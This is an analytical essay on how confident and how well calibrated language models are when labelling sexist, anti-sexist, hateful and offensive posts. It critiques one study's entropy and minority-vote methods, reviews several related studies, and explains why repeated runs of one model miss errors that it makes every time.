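Judging by its scores, Qwen appears not to have correctly identified any sexist or anti-sexist tweets. With the role-play prompt, it gave about 754 correct labels. If all of them were "neither", its recall was 67.1% for that category and zero for the other two. The average over three categories would then be 22.4%, but the reported average is 16.8%, which is the average over four. The results for the other prompts fit the same pattern with five categories. The extra categories were probably answers that matched none of the three permitted labels. With the content prompt, Qwen's accuracy was 1.6%, so it probably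 failed to answer in the required form, which is a different problem from misunderstanding sexism.

### Counter-speech mistaken for abuse

In the clearest misreading in the study, a model labelled a tweet about Conservatives who had "resorted to misogynist slurs" as sexist, although the writer was condemning the slurs. This is an error under the study's definitions, which count rebukes of sexist remarks as anti-sexist speech. The two longest prompts also included warnings that aggressive or offensive language does not by itself make a message sexist, and that anti-sexist texts may contain strong words.

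Models also missed counter-speech that did not mention sexism. One tweet pointed out that a newspaper editor who had been in line to run the media regulator would have been judging an article in that paper. The annotators considered this anti-sexist, presumably because they knew what the article was about, but a model labelled it "neither". Models sometimes made the opposite error. Someone remarked sarcastically that a woman politician was at least of the right gender, and a model labelled this anti-sexist.

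According to Dutta and Banducci, the models used both "sexist" and "anti-sexist" too often, and only a small share of those labels were correct. Their tables do not show how many of the 108 anti-sexist tweets each model called "sexist" and how many it called "neither". The difference matters because a platform may remove a post that opposes sexism, or penalize its author, if the model labels it "sexist", but leaves the post up if the label is "neither".

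### What the perplexities show

The researchers calculated the average perplexity of each model's answers, for which 1 means complete certainty. They compared tweets on which the annotators agreed with tweets on which they disagreed, using 510 tweets for which they had recorded this. They also compared tweets that always received the same label from a model with tweets whose label varied between runs. These are the averages for the role-play prompt:

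| Model | Annotators agreed | Annotators disagreed | Model's label stayed the same | Model's label varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 1.269 | 1.292 | 1.271 | 1.326 |
| Llama | 1.314 | 1.305 | 1.279 | 1.489 |
| FlanT5 | 1.049 | 1.078 | 1.035 | 1.240 |
| Qwen | 1.397 | 1.385 | 1.320 | 1.469 |
| Gemma | 9.112 | 25.029 | 8.866 | 16.208 |

Mistral's perplexity was nearly the same on agreed and disputed tweets (1.269 and 1.292). For a one-token answer, these values correspond to probabilities of 0.79 and 0.77. Llama was slightly more certain about the disputed tweets. Across all models and prompts, perplexity was higher on the disputed tweets in only nine of 20 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Gemma's averages are hard to interpret because a few extreme values inflate them.

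These figures do not support the paper's claim that perplexity rises with disagreement between annotators. They fit better with another remark in the paper, that perplexity is the same for ambiguous and unambiguous texts. In their work on emotion labels, Inoshita and colleagues also found only a weak link between a model's uncertainty and disagreement between people.

Perplexity was higher in all 20 comparisons when a model's own label varied between runs. This is expected, since a model that gives two labels similar probabilities will sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. The result does not show that perplexity can identify errors that the model repeats on every run.

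For tweets labelled sexist or anti-sexist, the researchers used only box plots to compare the perplexity of correct and incorrect labels. They concluded that the confidence measures did not reliably indicate accuracy. They give no AUROC, so a reader cannot tell whether perplexity was a weak indicator of accuracy or a useless one.

With the content prompt, Qwen showed the most extreme apparent overconfidence in the study. Its perplexity on the 510 tweets was about 1.16, close to complete certainty, while its accuracy on the full set was 1.6%. If most of its answers were not among the permitted labels, however, the low perplexity shows only that Qwen was confident about how to write its answer. A user would notice such answers after reading a few outputs, but a confident misreading of counter-speech looks like any other label.

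### Why the entropies are about 5

The strongest claim about overconfidence rests on predictive entropy. Dutta and Banducci report 48 averages, one for each combination of four models, four prompts and three categories, but none for FlanT5. Forty of the averages are 5.00 and the other eight are 4.99. Mistral and Llama have identical averages for all 12 combinations of prompt and category. Dutta and Banducci conclude that the models were often uniformly confident, even when they were wrong.

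Yet the entropy of three labels cannot exceed 1.10 nats, and an entropy of 5 nats would require about 148 equally likely labels. The appendix attributes the high values to a constant. It gives the formula

$$\text{PE} = -\sum_i p_i \log(p_i + \epsilon)$$

and explains that *ε* prevents the program from taking the logarithm of zero. Programmers normally use a tiny number for this, such as 0.0000000001. The researchers write that they added a constant of 5, following Kuhn and colleagues, and that this is why most of the values are close to 5.

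The formula as printed does not give that result. With *ε* = 5, the logarithm is always positive, so the minus sign makes the total negative. If one label has all the probability, the result is −ln 6, or −1.79. If the three labels are equally likely, it is −1.67. Every other set of probabilities gives a value between these two, such as −1.76 for 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03.

Adding 5 to the finished score would work, because a model that was almost certain of its label would have an entropy close to zero and a total of 5.00. The researchers probably did something like this. Their printed formula for perplexity is also wrong because it lacks a logarithm. It could only give values between 0.37 and 1, but all the reported perplexities are above 1.

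The reference to Kuhn and colleagues doesn't settle where the constant came from. Their published entropy equations do not contain it. Neither does LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.semantic_entropy*, a separate implementation of their method. It could still come from a detail of the original program that the equations leave out. Kuhn and colleagues estimate entropy by averaging the negative logarithms of the group probabilities:

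$$\text{score} = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} \log p(g_v)$$

Here *V* is the number of groups of answers with the same meaning, and *p(g<sub>v</sub>)* is the probability of group *v*. If a program subtracts 5 from each logarithm before averaging, every score rises by 5. This leaves the order of the scores unchanged, but anyone who reads a score as an entropy must first subtract the 5.

### Whether a score near zero means certainty

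Subtracting 5 from the published averages leaves 0.00 in 40 places and −0.01 in the other eight. A true entropy cannot be negative, so the score must be something else. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) offers a possible reason. According to its appendix, Kuhn and colleagues' program adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group without making the groups' totals sum to 1. If a model returns "sexist" twice, each time with a probability of 0.90, that group's total is 1.80, and its negative logarithm is −0.59. The score can therefore fall slightly below zero, although the totals would have to be very close to 1 to produce −0.01.

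If the scores were true entropies, averages this close to zero would mean that almost all the probability was on one label for almost every tweet. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that some labels varied between runs. If just 1% of tweets had been evenly split between two labels, the average entropy would be at least 0.007, and the published figure would be 5.01.

The comparisons between prompts raise a similar doubt. The researchers calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence for each pair of prompts and reported separate averages for tweets whose label changed between prompts. If a model puts nearly all its probability on "sexist" under one prompt and on "anti-sexist" under another, the divergence is close to its maximum of 0.69. For Gemma, the average on these tweets was below 0.0000001 for every pair of prompts, so the entropies and the divergences cannot both describe its label probabilities.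 The divergences are averaged over all the tokens in an answer, so they may barely reflect a change of label. FlanT5's figures make more sense, since its divergence was between 0.064 and 0.087 when the label changed, compared with between 0.006 and 0.009 when it stayed the same.

The paper also gives the standard version of entropy, which multiplies each logarithm by its probability. Under this version, a score near zero could even come from very improbable answers. If the probabilities add up to 1, the score is near zero only when one label has almost all of the probability, but if they don't, it is also near zero when every probability is tiny. For example, a long answer with a probability of 0.0001 contributes only 0.0009, which would appear in the table as 5.00 after the shift. The paper does not make clear which version produced the published figures.

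Rounding would hide any useful differences that remained. If every correct label had an entropy of 0.001 and every incorrect one 0.004, both would appear as 5.00, although the AUROC would be 1. The averages also mix correct and incorrect labels within each category, so even unrounded averages could not show whether entropy was higher for the errors.

Dutta and Banducci recommend perplexity over entropy for classification because the entropies hardly vary. But that lack of variation may come from how they calculated entropy, so it is not a good reason for other researchers to stop using it.

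### How the minority vote creates errors

The reference labels also affect what counts as a confident error. Three annotators labelled each tweet, and the researchers used the least common choice as the reference label to preserve views that a majority vote would discard. No tweet received both a "sexist" and an "anti-sexist" vote, so every split was between "neither" and one of the other two labels.

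The printed formula does something different. It selects the category with the fewest votes among all three categories, including any that received no votes:

$$y(x) = \arg\min_{c} \, n_c$$

Here *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of annotators who chose category *c*. When the vote is two to one, the formula as written always gives a label that nobody chose.

| Votes | Majority label | Minority-vote rule as described | Formula as printed |
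|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neither, 1 sexist | Neither | Sexist | Anti-sexist |
| 2 sexist, 1 neither | Sexist | Neither | Anti-sexist |
| 2 neither, 1 anti-sexist | Neither | Anti-sexist | Sexist |
| 2 anti-sexist, 1 neither | Anti-sexist | Neither | Sexist |
| 3 neither | Neither | Neither | Tie between sexist and anti-sexist |

The researchers surely did not apply the formula literally. In the last row, their order of preference for ties would turn a unanimous "neither" into "sexist", but 1,123 tweets are labeled "neither". They most likely chose the least common label among those with at least one vote.

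Even so, the rule often works against its purpose. If two annotators miss a coded insult and the third notices it, the third annotator's label becomes the reference label, which is a reasonable way to protect a minority view. But if two annotators notice the insult and one misses it, the reference label becomes "neither". A model that answers "sexist" then agrees with two of the three people and is still marked wrong. If the model is highly confident, its answer looks like a confident error. Counting a tweet as sexist whenever at least one annotator labeled it sexist would have protected the minority view without this problem.

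A model that matched the majority every time would count as wrong on every split tweet. The paper does not report how many of the 510 tweets were split, but 100 such tweets would lower the model's accuracy on the full set by about seven percentage points. The rule could therefore change which combinations of model and prompt beat the constant answer. It could also affect any comparison of confidence between correct and incorrect labels, because some "incorrect" labels would be ones most annotators chose.

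The study's method reduces each set of votes to a single label, as a majority vote does, although an abstract on the website of the machine learning conference NeurIPS describes the method as preserving disagreements among annotators. A soft label would have kept the two-to-one split.

### Whether the models were overconfident

The same abstract repeats that the models were "usually overconfident even when wrong". But the paper does not report expected calibration error (ECE) or any other measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

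If each answer was a single token, the perplexities allow a rough check of calibration, because a model's average confidence must be at least 1 divided by its average perplexity. With the role-play prompt, FlanT5's average perplexity was at most 1.240, the figure for tweets on which its label varied. Its average confidence was therefore at least 81%, while its accuracy was 77.0%, so it was overconfident. Mistral's average confidence was at least 75% by the same calculation, but its accuracy was 82.6%, so it may have been overconfident, underconfident or neither. Gemma's perplexities were high, so they give no evidence that it was confident.

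These estimates are fragile because "anti-sexist" probably takes several tokens and the models sometimes added other words. They also use the minority-vote labels. But they suggest that the five models differed more than the phrase "usually overconfident" implies.

The study provides good evidence that small models often fail to recognize counter-speech and sometimes mistake it for abuse. It also gives some reason to doubt that perplexity can identify the tweets people disagree about. Dutta and Banducci could test the claim about overconfidence without collecting more tweets. They would need the probability of each label for each tweet to calculate ECE and AUROC separately for the anti-sexist tweets. Repeating the calculation with majority labels would show how many of the confident errors came from the voting rule.

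## Confident errors in tests of hate speech and offensive language

The study of anti-sexist speech described confident misreadings but did not measure calibration. Other researchers have measured it for hate speech and offensive language. They found that models are often nearly as confident about coded or disputed texts as about plain ones, but that on some tests token probabilities still separated errors from correct labels well.

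### Three kinds of confidence score on implicit hate speech

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested whether three models that are now old (LLaMA-2-7b, Mixtral-8x7b and GPT-3.5-Turbo) could recognize implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility indirectly. They used 1,200 statements from Latent Hatred, 1,200 from SBIC (a collection of posts labelled for social bias) and 260 from ToxiGen (a set of machine-written statements that were much easier to classify). They removed statements that contained profanity and kept equal numbers of hateful and harmless ones. The table shows the results for GPT-3.5.

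| Confidence score | Latent Hatred: ECE | Latent Hatred: AUROC | SBIC: ECE | SBIC: AUROC | ToxiGen: ECE | ToxiGen: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.054 | 0.580 | 0.085 | 0.627 | 0.144 | 0.788 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.170 | 0.575 | 0.070 | 0.671 | 0.035 | 0.704 |
| Token probability | 0.151 | 0.667 | 0.067 | 0.858 | 0.045 | 0.959 |

On Latent Hatred, stated confidence had by far the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but its AUROC of 0.580 was close to chance. The good calibration may be a coincidence. Judging by its precision and recall, GPT-3.5 labelled about 72% of these statements correctly, and the confidences in the prompt's six worked examples averaged 73%. A model that always gave 73% as its confidence would be almost perfectly calibrated on this dataset, but its AUROC would be 0.5. On ToxiGen, where GPT-3.5 was right at least 96% of the time, its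 stated confidence was too low and the ECE rose to 0.144.

Token probabilities had a similar problem. LLaMA-2's were mostly above 0.9 and Mixtral's mostly between 0.5 and 0.7, regardless of the dataset's difficulty. As a result, LLaMA-2 looked overconfident on Latent Hatred (ECE 0.154) and well calibrated on ToxiGen (0.041), while Mixtral looked well calibrated on Latent Hatred (0.048) and underconfident on ToxiGen (0.220). A low ECE on one dataset is weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated on a harder or easier one.

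Token probability separated correct from incorrect labels fairly well on SBIC, so Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that none of the three kinds of score does so effectively. GPT-3.5 made between about 165 and 190 errors on SBIC, depending on the prompt, and the AUROC was 0.858. A user who sent the least confident labels to human reviewers would have caught many of those errors. The AUROC of 0.959 on ToxiGen is less informative, because with any single prompt GPT-3.5 made only four to ten errors, all of them hateful statements that it missed.

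On Latent Hatred, token probability was a much weaker guide, with an AUROC of 0.667. Changing the prompt made little difference, with AUROCs between 0.638 and 0.683 across the five prompts.

Errors in the reference labels could cause part of the weakness. Suppose a model labels 100 statements and gets 20 wrong, and its confidence is lower on all 20 errors than on any correct label. Its AUROC should be 1. But if the reference labels for ten of the 80 correct answers are wrong, those ten count as errors even though the model is as confident in them as in the other 70. The measured AUROC falls to (20 + 5)/30, or 0.83. Disputed reference labels have the same effect, so a low AUROC on a contested category may make the confidence score look worse than it is.

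Mixtral's stated confidence, by contrast, was no better than chance on any of the datasets, with AUROCs of 0.500, 0.501 and 0.495. Noisy labels are not a plausible explanation, because Mixtral's token probabilities had AUROCs between 0.645 and 0.909 on the same datasets.

Many of the errors were false alarms. LLaMA-2 and Mixtral tended to label statements that mentioned certain groups or sensitive topics as hateful. One such statement in the data, "vandals target black womans maryland home", is harmless and reports a crime. When Mixtral had to choose between lettered answers, it labelled all 1,200 SBIC statements as hateful. GPT-3.5's errors were more balanced, with slightly more missed hateful statements than false alarms.

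### Tweets on which annotators disagreed

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM an Overconfident Judge?*, examined how language models judge offensive language when people disagree about it. They used 10,753 tweets on subjects such as Black Lives Matter and the 2020 US election, each labelled as offensive or not by five trained annotators. Twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, were given a definition of offensive language and answered "yes" or "no". The majority vote was the reference label. The last column of the table shows the share of annotators who agreed with the majority, which is 80% when the vote is four to one.

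| Annotators' vote | Tweets | Six commercial models (average accuracy) | Six open models (average accuracy) | GPT-4o | Annotators who agree with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 4,535 | 88.3% | 86.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| 4 to 1 | 3,156 | 71.9% | 69.2% | 80.7% | 80% |
| 3 to 2 | 3,062 | 57.4% | 56.4% | 59.9% | 60% |

On the split tweets, GPT-4o agreed with the majority about as often as the annotators did, although the researchers describe its drop in accuracy as an inability to resolve subjective cases. The comparison slightly favours the annotators, because each one's vote helped to decide the majority. GPT-4o's 60% accuracy on three-to-two votes therefore doesn't show that it was worse than a person. Annotation errors also explain few of the disagreements. Other researchers checked 2,570 of the disputed tweets by hand and found such errors in only 12.

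To measure how certain the models were, Lu, Ma and colleagues ran each one except o1 at five temperatures from 0 to 1 and recorded the share of runs that answered "offensive". Runs agreed less on the tweets that split annotators three to two than on the others, but Cohen's kappa was still above 0.75 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement). With two labels, this means two runs gave the same answer at least 87% of the time on average, although the models matched the majority on only about 57% of these tweets.

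They also measured the squared difference between the share of runs and the share of annotators that chose "offensive". On a three-to-two tweet, a model that always gives the majority label scores (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, and one that always gives the minority label scores (1 − 0.4)², or 0.36. A completely certain model with GPT-4o's accuracy on these tweets would average 0.24, and a model that answered "offensive" in exactly half its runs would score 0.01. GPT-4o scored 0.19, much closer to the 0.24 for complete certainty than to the 0 for matching the annotators' split.

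Some of the models' apparent overconfidence comes from the choice of temperatures. Suppose a model gives "offensive" a probability of 0.70 at a temperature of 1. The probability rises to 0.76 at a temperature of 0.75, 0.84 at 0.5 and 0.97 at 0.25, and at 0 the model always answers "offensive". Averaged over the five temperatures, it would be expected to answer "offensive" 85% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that they did not use token probabilities or calculate ECE.

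A model can be overconfident on disputed tweets without being overconfident overall, if it fails to tell hard tweets from easy ones. GPT-4o was right on 80% of all the tweets. If it had attached a confidence of 0.80 to every label, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall, but 14 points underconfident on the unanimous tweets and 20 points overconfident on the three-to-two tweets. The models in this study probably were overconfident overall and also failed to tell hard tweets from easy ones, because their runs agreed at least 87% of the time even on the hardest tweets, and no model's overall accuracy exceeded 80.4%.

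The models also tended to label tweets offensive. When three annotators considered a tweet harmless and two considered it offensive, the models agreed with the majority only 45.8% of the time. One such tweet began "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)". A platform that removed everything these models labelled offensive would remove more than half of the tweets in this group.

#### Adding disputed examples to prompts and training

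Lu, Ma and colleagues then tested whether examples of disputed tweets would help. They put labelled tweets in GPT-4o's prompt, varying how far the annotators had agreed on them. Every combination of agreement levels improved accuracy. The best combination, unanimous tweets and tweets on which the annotators had split three to two, raised it from 80.1% to 83.9%. The combined prompts also contained more examples, which may explain part of the improvement.

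On tweets that split the annotators three to two, every set of examples in the prompt made GPT-4o more accurate but increased the squared difference between its answers and the annotators' division, from 0.192 to between 0.198 and 0.211. Since better accuracy would by itself have reduced the difference, GPT-4o must have become more certain. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, also became more accurate, but its squared difference on these tweets fell from about 0.24 to between 0.18 and 0.20, although the researchers describe its results as closely similar. Examples in the prompt therefore do not affect confidence predictably.

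Training had larger effects. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on the three-to-two tweets in the test set, after further training on tweets with different levels of agreement.

| Training tweets | Accuracy on 3-to-2 tweets | Squared difference from annotators | Accuracy on all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.229 | 70.9% |
| 5 to 0 only | 58.2% | 0.237 | 75.8% |
| 3 to 2 only | 56.3% | 0.167 | 74.0% |
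| All three levels | 64.4% | 0.215 | 84.2% |

Training on split tweets alone made the model much less certain about them but improved its accuracy little. Training on all three levels gave the best accuracy, comparable to GPT-4o with examples, but brought back most of the excess certainty. A developer who chose the most accurate version would still get a model whose certainty did not show where people disagree.

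#### Disagreement between models

Different models disagreed on these tweets far more than repeated runs of one model did. Cohen's kappa for agreement between GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 on the three-to-two tweets was 0.28, and several other pairs were below 0.4. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) similarly found that 13 models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided people. Most of them also changed their labels more often on those texts when the prompt changed slightly. Using a second model or rewording the prompt can therefore reveal a dispute that ten identical runs would miss.

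But models can also share errors. Wang and Song (*Same Sentence, Different Construct*, 2026) tested four models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short statements designed to expose weaknesses in hate-speech classifiers. All four models were wrong on the same statement 9.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. These shared errors were concentrated in statements that abuse individuals, which the models classified as hate speech, contrary to HateCheck's labels. On such statements, agreement among four models provides little more evidence than one model's answer.

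### Overconfidence, irony and safety training

In *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) make the broadest claim about confidence, reporting "systemic overconfidence that renders self-reported certainty unreliable" in models that classify hate speech. They compared models trained to avoid harmful content with "uncensored" models that had little such training, and asked the models to adopt political personas. Under a strict scoring rule, the models trained to avoid harmful content were right 69.0% of the time and the uncensored models 64.1%.

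Those figures replace the ones in their 2025 preprint, which gave 78.7% for the safety-trained models. The gap between the groups has shrunk from 14.6 percentage points to 4.9. The published version also attributes the difference to the models as companies deploy them, rather than to safety training alone. This more cautious claim is sensible, because such models may also differ in size, training data and other respects.

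An accuracy of 69.0% makes the claim of overconfidence plausible. The survey by Shorinwa and colleagues found that models usually state confidences between 80 and 100%. If these models did the same, their average confidence was at least 11 points too high. But the claim concerns stated confidence, and it does not show that the models' token probabilities are equally uninformative. Zhang and colleagues found that token probability separated errors from correct labels better than stated confidence did on every dataset they tested.

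Selvaganapathy and Nasim also found that all the models failed on irony and that performance differed greatly between targeted groups. An ironic post often uses the words of the view it mocks, much as the tweet about "misogynist slurs" repeated the vocabulary of the abuse it condemned. A political persona swayed the safety-trained models less than the uncensored ones, which makes their labels more stable but not necessarily correct.

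### Reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are an especially difficult case because members of a group may use them with pride or affection, while outsiders use the same words as insults. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) tested five models on tweets by people with non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned 109 tweets into templates and inserted different LGBTQ+ slurs. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged whether each resulting tweet would be harmful if the author belonged to the targeted group and if the author did not.

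The language models did worst, with F1 scores of at most 0.24, when the text suggested that its author belonged to the group. This should have been the easier case, because evidence that the author belongs to the group usually makes harm less likely. However, the templates were an unusually hard sample, because the researchers had selected tweets that another classifier, Detoxify, had rated highly toxic.

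Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested whether systems built for moderation do better. Google is retiring Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring toxic comments, and platforms are turning to language models instead. Chance and Chang compared four specialized moderation systems with four general-purpose models on 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which they call the n-word, the f-word and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and the majority judged about 59% of the uses to be reclaimed.

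Cohen's kappa between the systems and the majority label ranged from −0.10, slightly below chance, to 0.30, which is still poor agreement. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation did better, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. Nearly every system had a negative kappa on the n-word.

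The four moderation systems failed in different ways:

- WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, and nearly every derogatory use as well. Its developers built it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, so this is partly a test of a tool outside its intended use.
- LlamaGuard 3, from Meta, flagged posts with the f-word and the n-word at its highest rates even when the use was reclaimed. It assigned reclaimed and derogatory posts to largely the same category, "hate".
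- Omni-Moderation returns scores instead of a single flag. Many reclaimed posts received raised scores for harassment and hate, while many derogatory uses of the b-word received hate scores close to zero.
- ShieldGemma, from Google, returns the probability that a post breaks a written policy. With its standard hate-speech policy, it flagged too many reclaimed uses.

Omni-Moderation's errors are the most relevant to triage, because a platform that accepted "no violation" for every post with a very low hate score would let derogatory posts through without human review. However, the model's scores estimate whether a post contains hate or harassment, while the annotators' labels record whether a slur is reclaimed, so a gap between them is not a calibration error.

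Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. F1 for reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system. The average gap between the two uses moved by 0.07 in the right direction, although Chance and Chang describe the fall as uniform and say it did not improve the separation. They do not report an AUROC, which would show whether the ranking improved. The lower scores also increased the risk of missing real abuse.

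Repeated runs did not expose these errors. Three of the general-purpose models, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and WildChat, gave essentially the same written reasons in all three runs, even though their labels agreed poorly with the community's. Adding definitions mostly changed the reasons they gave, and words from the supplied definition of "reclaimed" began to appear in explanations of why a use was derogatory.

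The comparison between people and models was not entirely fair. The annotators had to assume that the author belonged to the community in question, but only the longer prompt gave the models the same assumption. A careful person who saw only the post might also have called it derogatory. Platforms face the same problem when their classifiers receive a post without the author's profile or the surrounding conversation. Missing information of this kind should lead to low confidence, but WildGuard flagged every post in which the slur was reclaimed.

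### Which failures persist in 2026

Chance and Chang published their audit in November 2026, but its general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Gemma 2, date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models make far fewer errors on clear cases. In September 2026, Wang and Song tested DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash on HateCheck. Each scored between 0.953 and 0.966 in balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hateful and on harmless statements). However, HateCheck has been public since 2021, and its short, constructed statements are simpler than most posts.

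The new models still made some of the older errors. They flagged reclaimed slurs as hateful, which accounted for most of the apparent differences between groups in false alarms. Two of the models also missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) found that GPT-OSS-120B, Mistral-Medium and Qwen3-32B all tended to rate posts as more offensive or hateful than the reference labels did. Lu, Ma and colleagues had found a similar lean towards "offensive" in older models.

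Models are also only modestly accurate when categories are less clear-cut. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, models sorted sentences into factual statements, the writer's opinion and a mixture of the two. Claude Sonnet 5 matched the most common human label 71.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 66.8% and Qwen3-32B 62.7%. They agreed with people fairly well on factual sentences but differed considerably on the other two. As with the three-to-two tweets, some of these mismatches may reflect disagreements among people that no model could resolve.

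Weak ranking is harder to assess because it varies with the model and the confidence score. On Facebook's hate-speech rules, for example, Jev's confidence separated correct from incorrect choices much better than Laya's. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a language model to find toxic conversations among software developers. A threshold on the model's confidence flagged 15 of 898 conversations for review and caught 14% of the model's errors. A small classifier that used the model's scores for eight kinds of event caught 69% of the errors.

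These percentages fit a total of 91 errors, of which the threshold caught 13 and the classifier 63. If so, 13 of the 15 labels below the threshold were wrong. Low confidence was a strong sign of error, but it was rare. The paper calls the model poorly calibrated, yet with 91 errors it would have been right 90% of the time, so its high average confidence was largely justified. A reviewer who checked only the labels below the threshold would have missed the other 78 errors, which were mixed in with correct labels above it.

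There is less evidence that current models are overconfident than that they are inaccurate. Selvaganapathy and Nasim report overconfidence in stated confidence, and Jev was overconfident in its surest choices on Facebook's rules. Among small open models, *Language, Culture, and Ideology* (2025) found that Gemma 3 4B gave "offensive" a probability above 0.95 or no higher than 0.05 for 84% of its judgements of political tweets. Qwen3-4B behaved almost identically, and both leaned strongly towards "offensive". Such extreme probabilities are justified only if the labels are nearly always right, which is unlikely on tweets that divide people. The larger 2026 models may be better calibrated, but high scores on HateCheck cannot establish that, because accuracy on clear statements does not show how confident a model is about disputed ones.

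## Why a model can be consistently and confidently wrong

In the tests of hate speech and offensive language, models repeated many of their errors from run to run. Entropy, perplexity and sampling agreement, the common uncertainty measures, reflect how much a model's outputs vary, so they tend to miss errors that the model makes every time.

### One hundred identical runs

The annotators labelled the tweet about Conservatives who had "resorted to misogynist slurs" as anti-sexist. Suppose a model gives "sexist" a probability of 0.999 and the other two labels 0.0005 each. If the model is run 100 times, there is a 90% chance that every run will return "sexist", which gives a sampling agreement of 1. The entropy is 0.009 nats and the perplexity is 1.001. All three measures indicate almost complete certainty, although the label is wrong.

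Another 900 runs would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers "sexist", which was never in doubt. Similarly, if a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too heavy, weighing yourself repeatedly averages out the random error, which differs between readings, but not the systematic error of two kilograms.

Running a model 100 times on the same tweet is more like asking one reviewer 100 times than asking 100 reviewers. All the runs use the same model and the same prompt, so whatever made the model misread the tweet once will make it misread the tweet again. If 100 people judged the tweet independently and each had a 70% chance of being right, the majority would almost certainly be right, because different people would make different mistakes.

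Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that most uncertainty measures for language models are a form of clustering. Semantic entropy, for example, is low when most sampled answers fall into one group, which shows that the answers agree but not that they are right. Chen and colleagues do not count token-level entropy and perplexity as clustering, but their objection applies to any measure not linked to external truth.

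They also compared semantic entropy, P(True) and a third measure on the same questions. Only about 15 to 37% of the questions in one measure's most uncertain tenth were also in another's, compared with the 10% expected by chance. Reviewers who checked the most uncertain answers would therefore see mostly different ones depending on which measure they used.

### Uncertainty from the model and from the item

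Researchers distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, such as when a model has never learned that a certain word is a coded insult, and more training data could fix it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the item itself. If a remark could be sincere or sarcastic and nothing else is known about it, more training won't help the model tell which it was. Reasonable disagreement about a label is also aleatoric.

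Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, define both by comparing the model's probabilities *p* with the true probabilities *p\**. For a contested category, *p\** could be the shares of people who would choose each label. The total uncertainty is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k \ln p_k}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k \ln p^*_k}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_k p^*_k \ln \frac{p^*_k}{p_k}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

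The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true probabilities, and the epistemic part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. The table applies the formula to a few hypothetical tweets.

| People's labels | Model's probability for "sexist" | Model's entropy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All "sexist" | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.001 |
| All "anti-sexist" | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0 | 7.60 |
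| 60% "sexist", 40% "anti-sexist" | 0.999 | 0.009 | 0.67 | 2.37 |
| 60% "sexist", 40% "anti-sexist" | 0.60 (and 0.40 for "anti-sexist") | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |

A user sees only the model's entropy, which is lowest in the three cases where the model gives "sexist" a probability of 0.999. In two of those cases, the model is badly wrong about people's judgements. Entropy is highest in the case where the model matches people's judgements exactly.

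Since the true probabilities are normally unknown, researchers often estimate the two parts from several models instead. They average the models' probabilities and split the entropy of the average:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar{p})}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)}_{\text{estimated aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\text{MI}}_{\text{estimated epistemic}}$$

Here *p<sub>m</sub>* is the set of probabilities from model *m*, and *p̄* is the average over all *M* models. The mutual information (MI) is high when each model is certain but the models disagree. Suppose a second model gives "anti-sexist" a probability of 0.999 for the tweet about slurs. The average is then split about evenly, with an entropy of 0.70. The models' own entropies average 0.009, so the mutual information is 0.69, which correctly indicates that at least one model has misread the tweet.

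Every *p<sub>m</sub>* is the same when one model is run repeatedly, so the mutual information is zero however wrong the model is. More runs therefore can't replace a second model, and a second model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake. Wang and Song found that four current models often made the same errors on HateCheck.

### Why low entropy is still informative on clear questions

Tomov and colleagues also explain why entropy works well on questions with one correct answer. For these questions, epistemic uncertainty is −ln of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. If the entropy is high, no answer, including the correct one, can have a very high probability. With two labels, for example, an entropy of at least 0.61 means that neither label has a probability above 0.70.

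Low entropy gives no such certainty, because the model may have put nearly all its probability on the wrong label. But a model that is good on average cannot do this often. If it gives a wrong label a probability of at least *γ*, the correct label has at most 1 − *γ*, so the model's loss on that text (the penalty used in pretraining) is at least −ln(1 − *γ*). A low average loss leaves room for only a few such errors:

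$$\text{share of confident labels that are wrong} \le \frac{L}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\, c}$$

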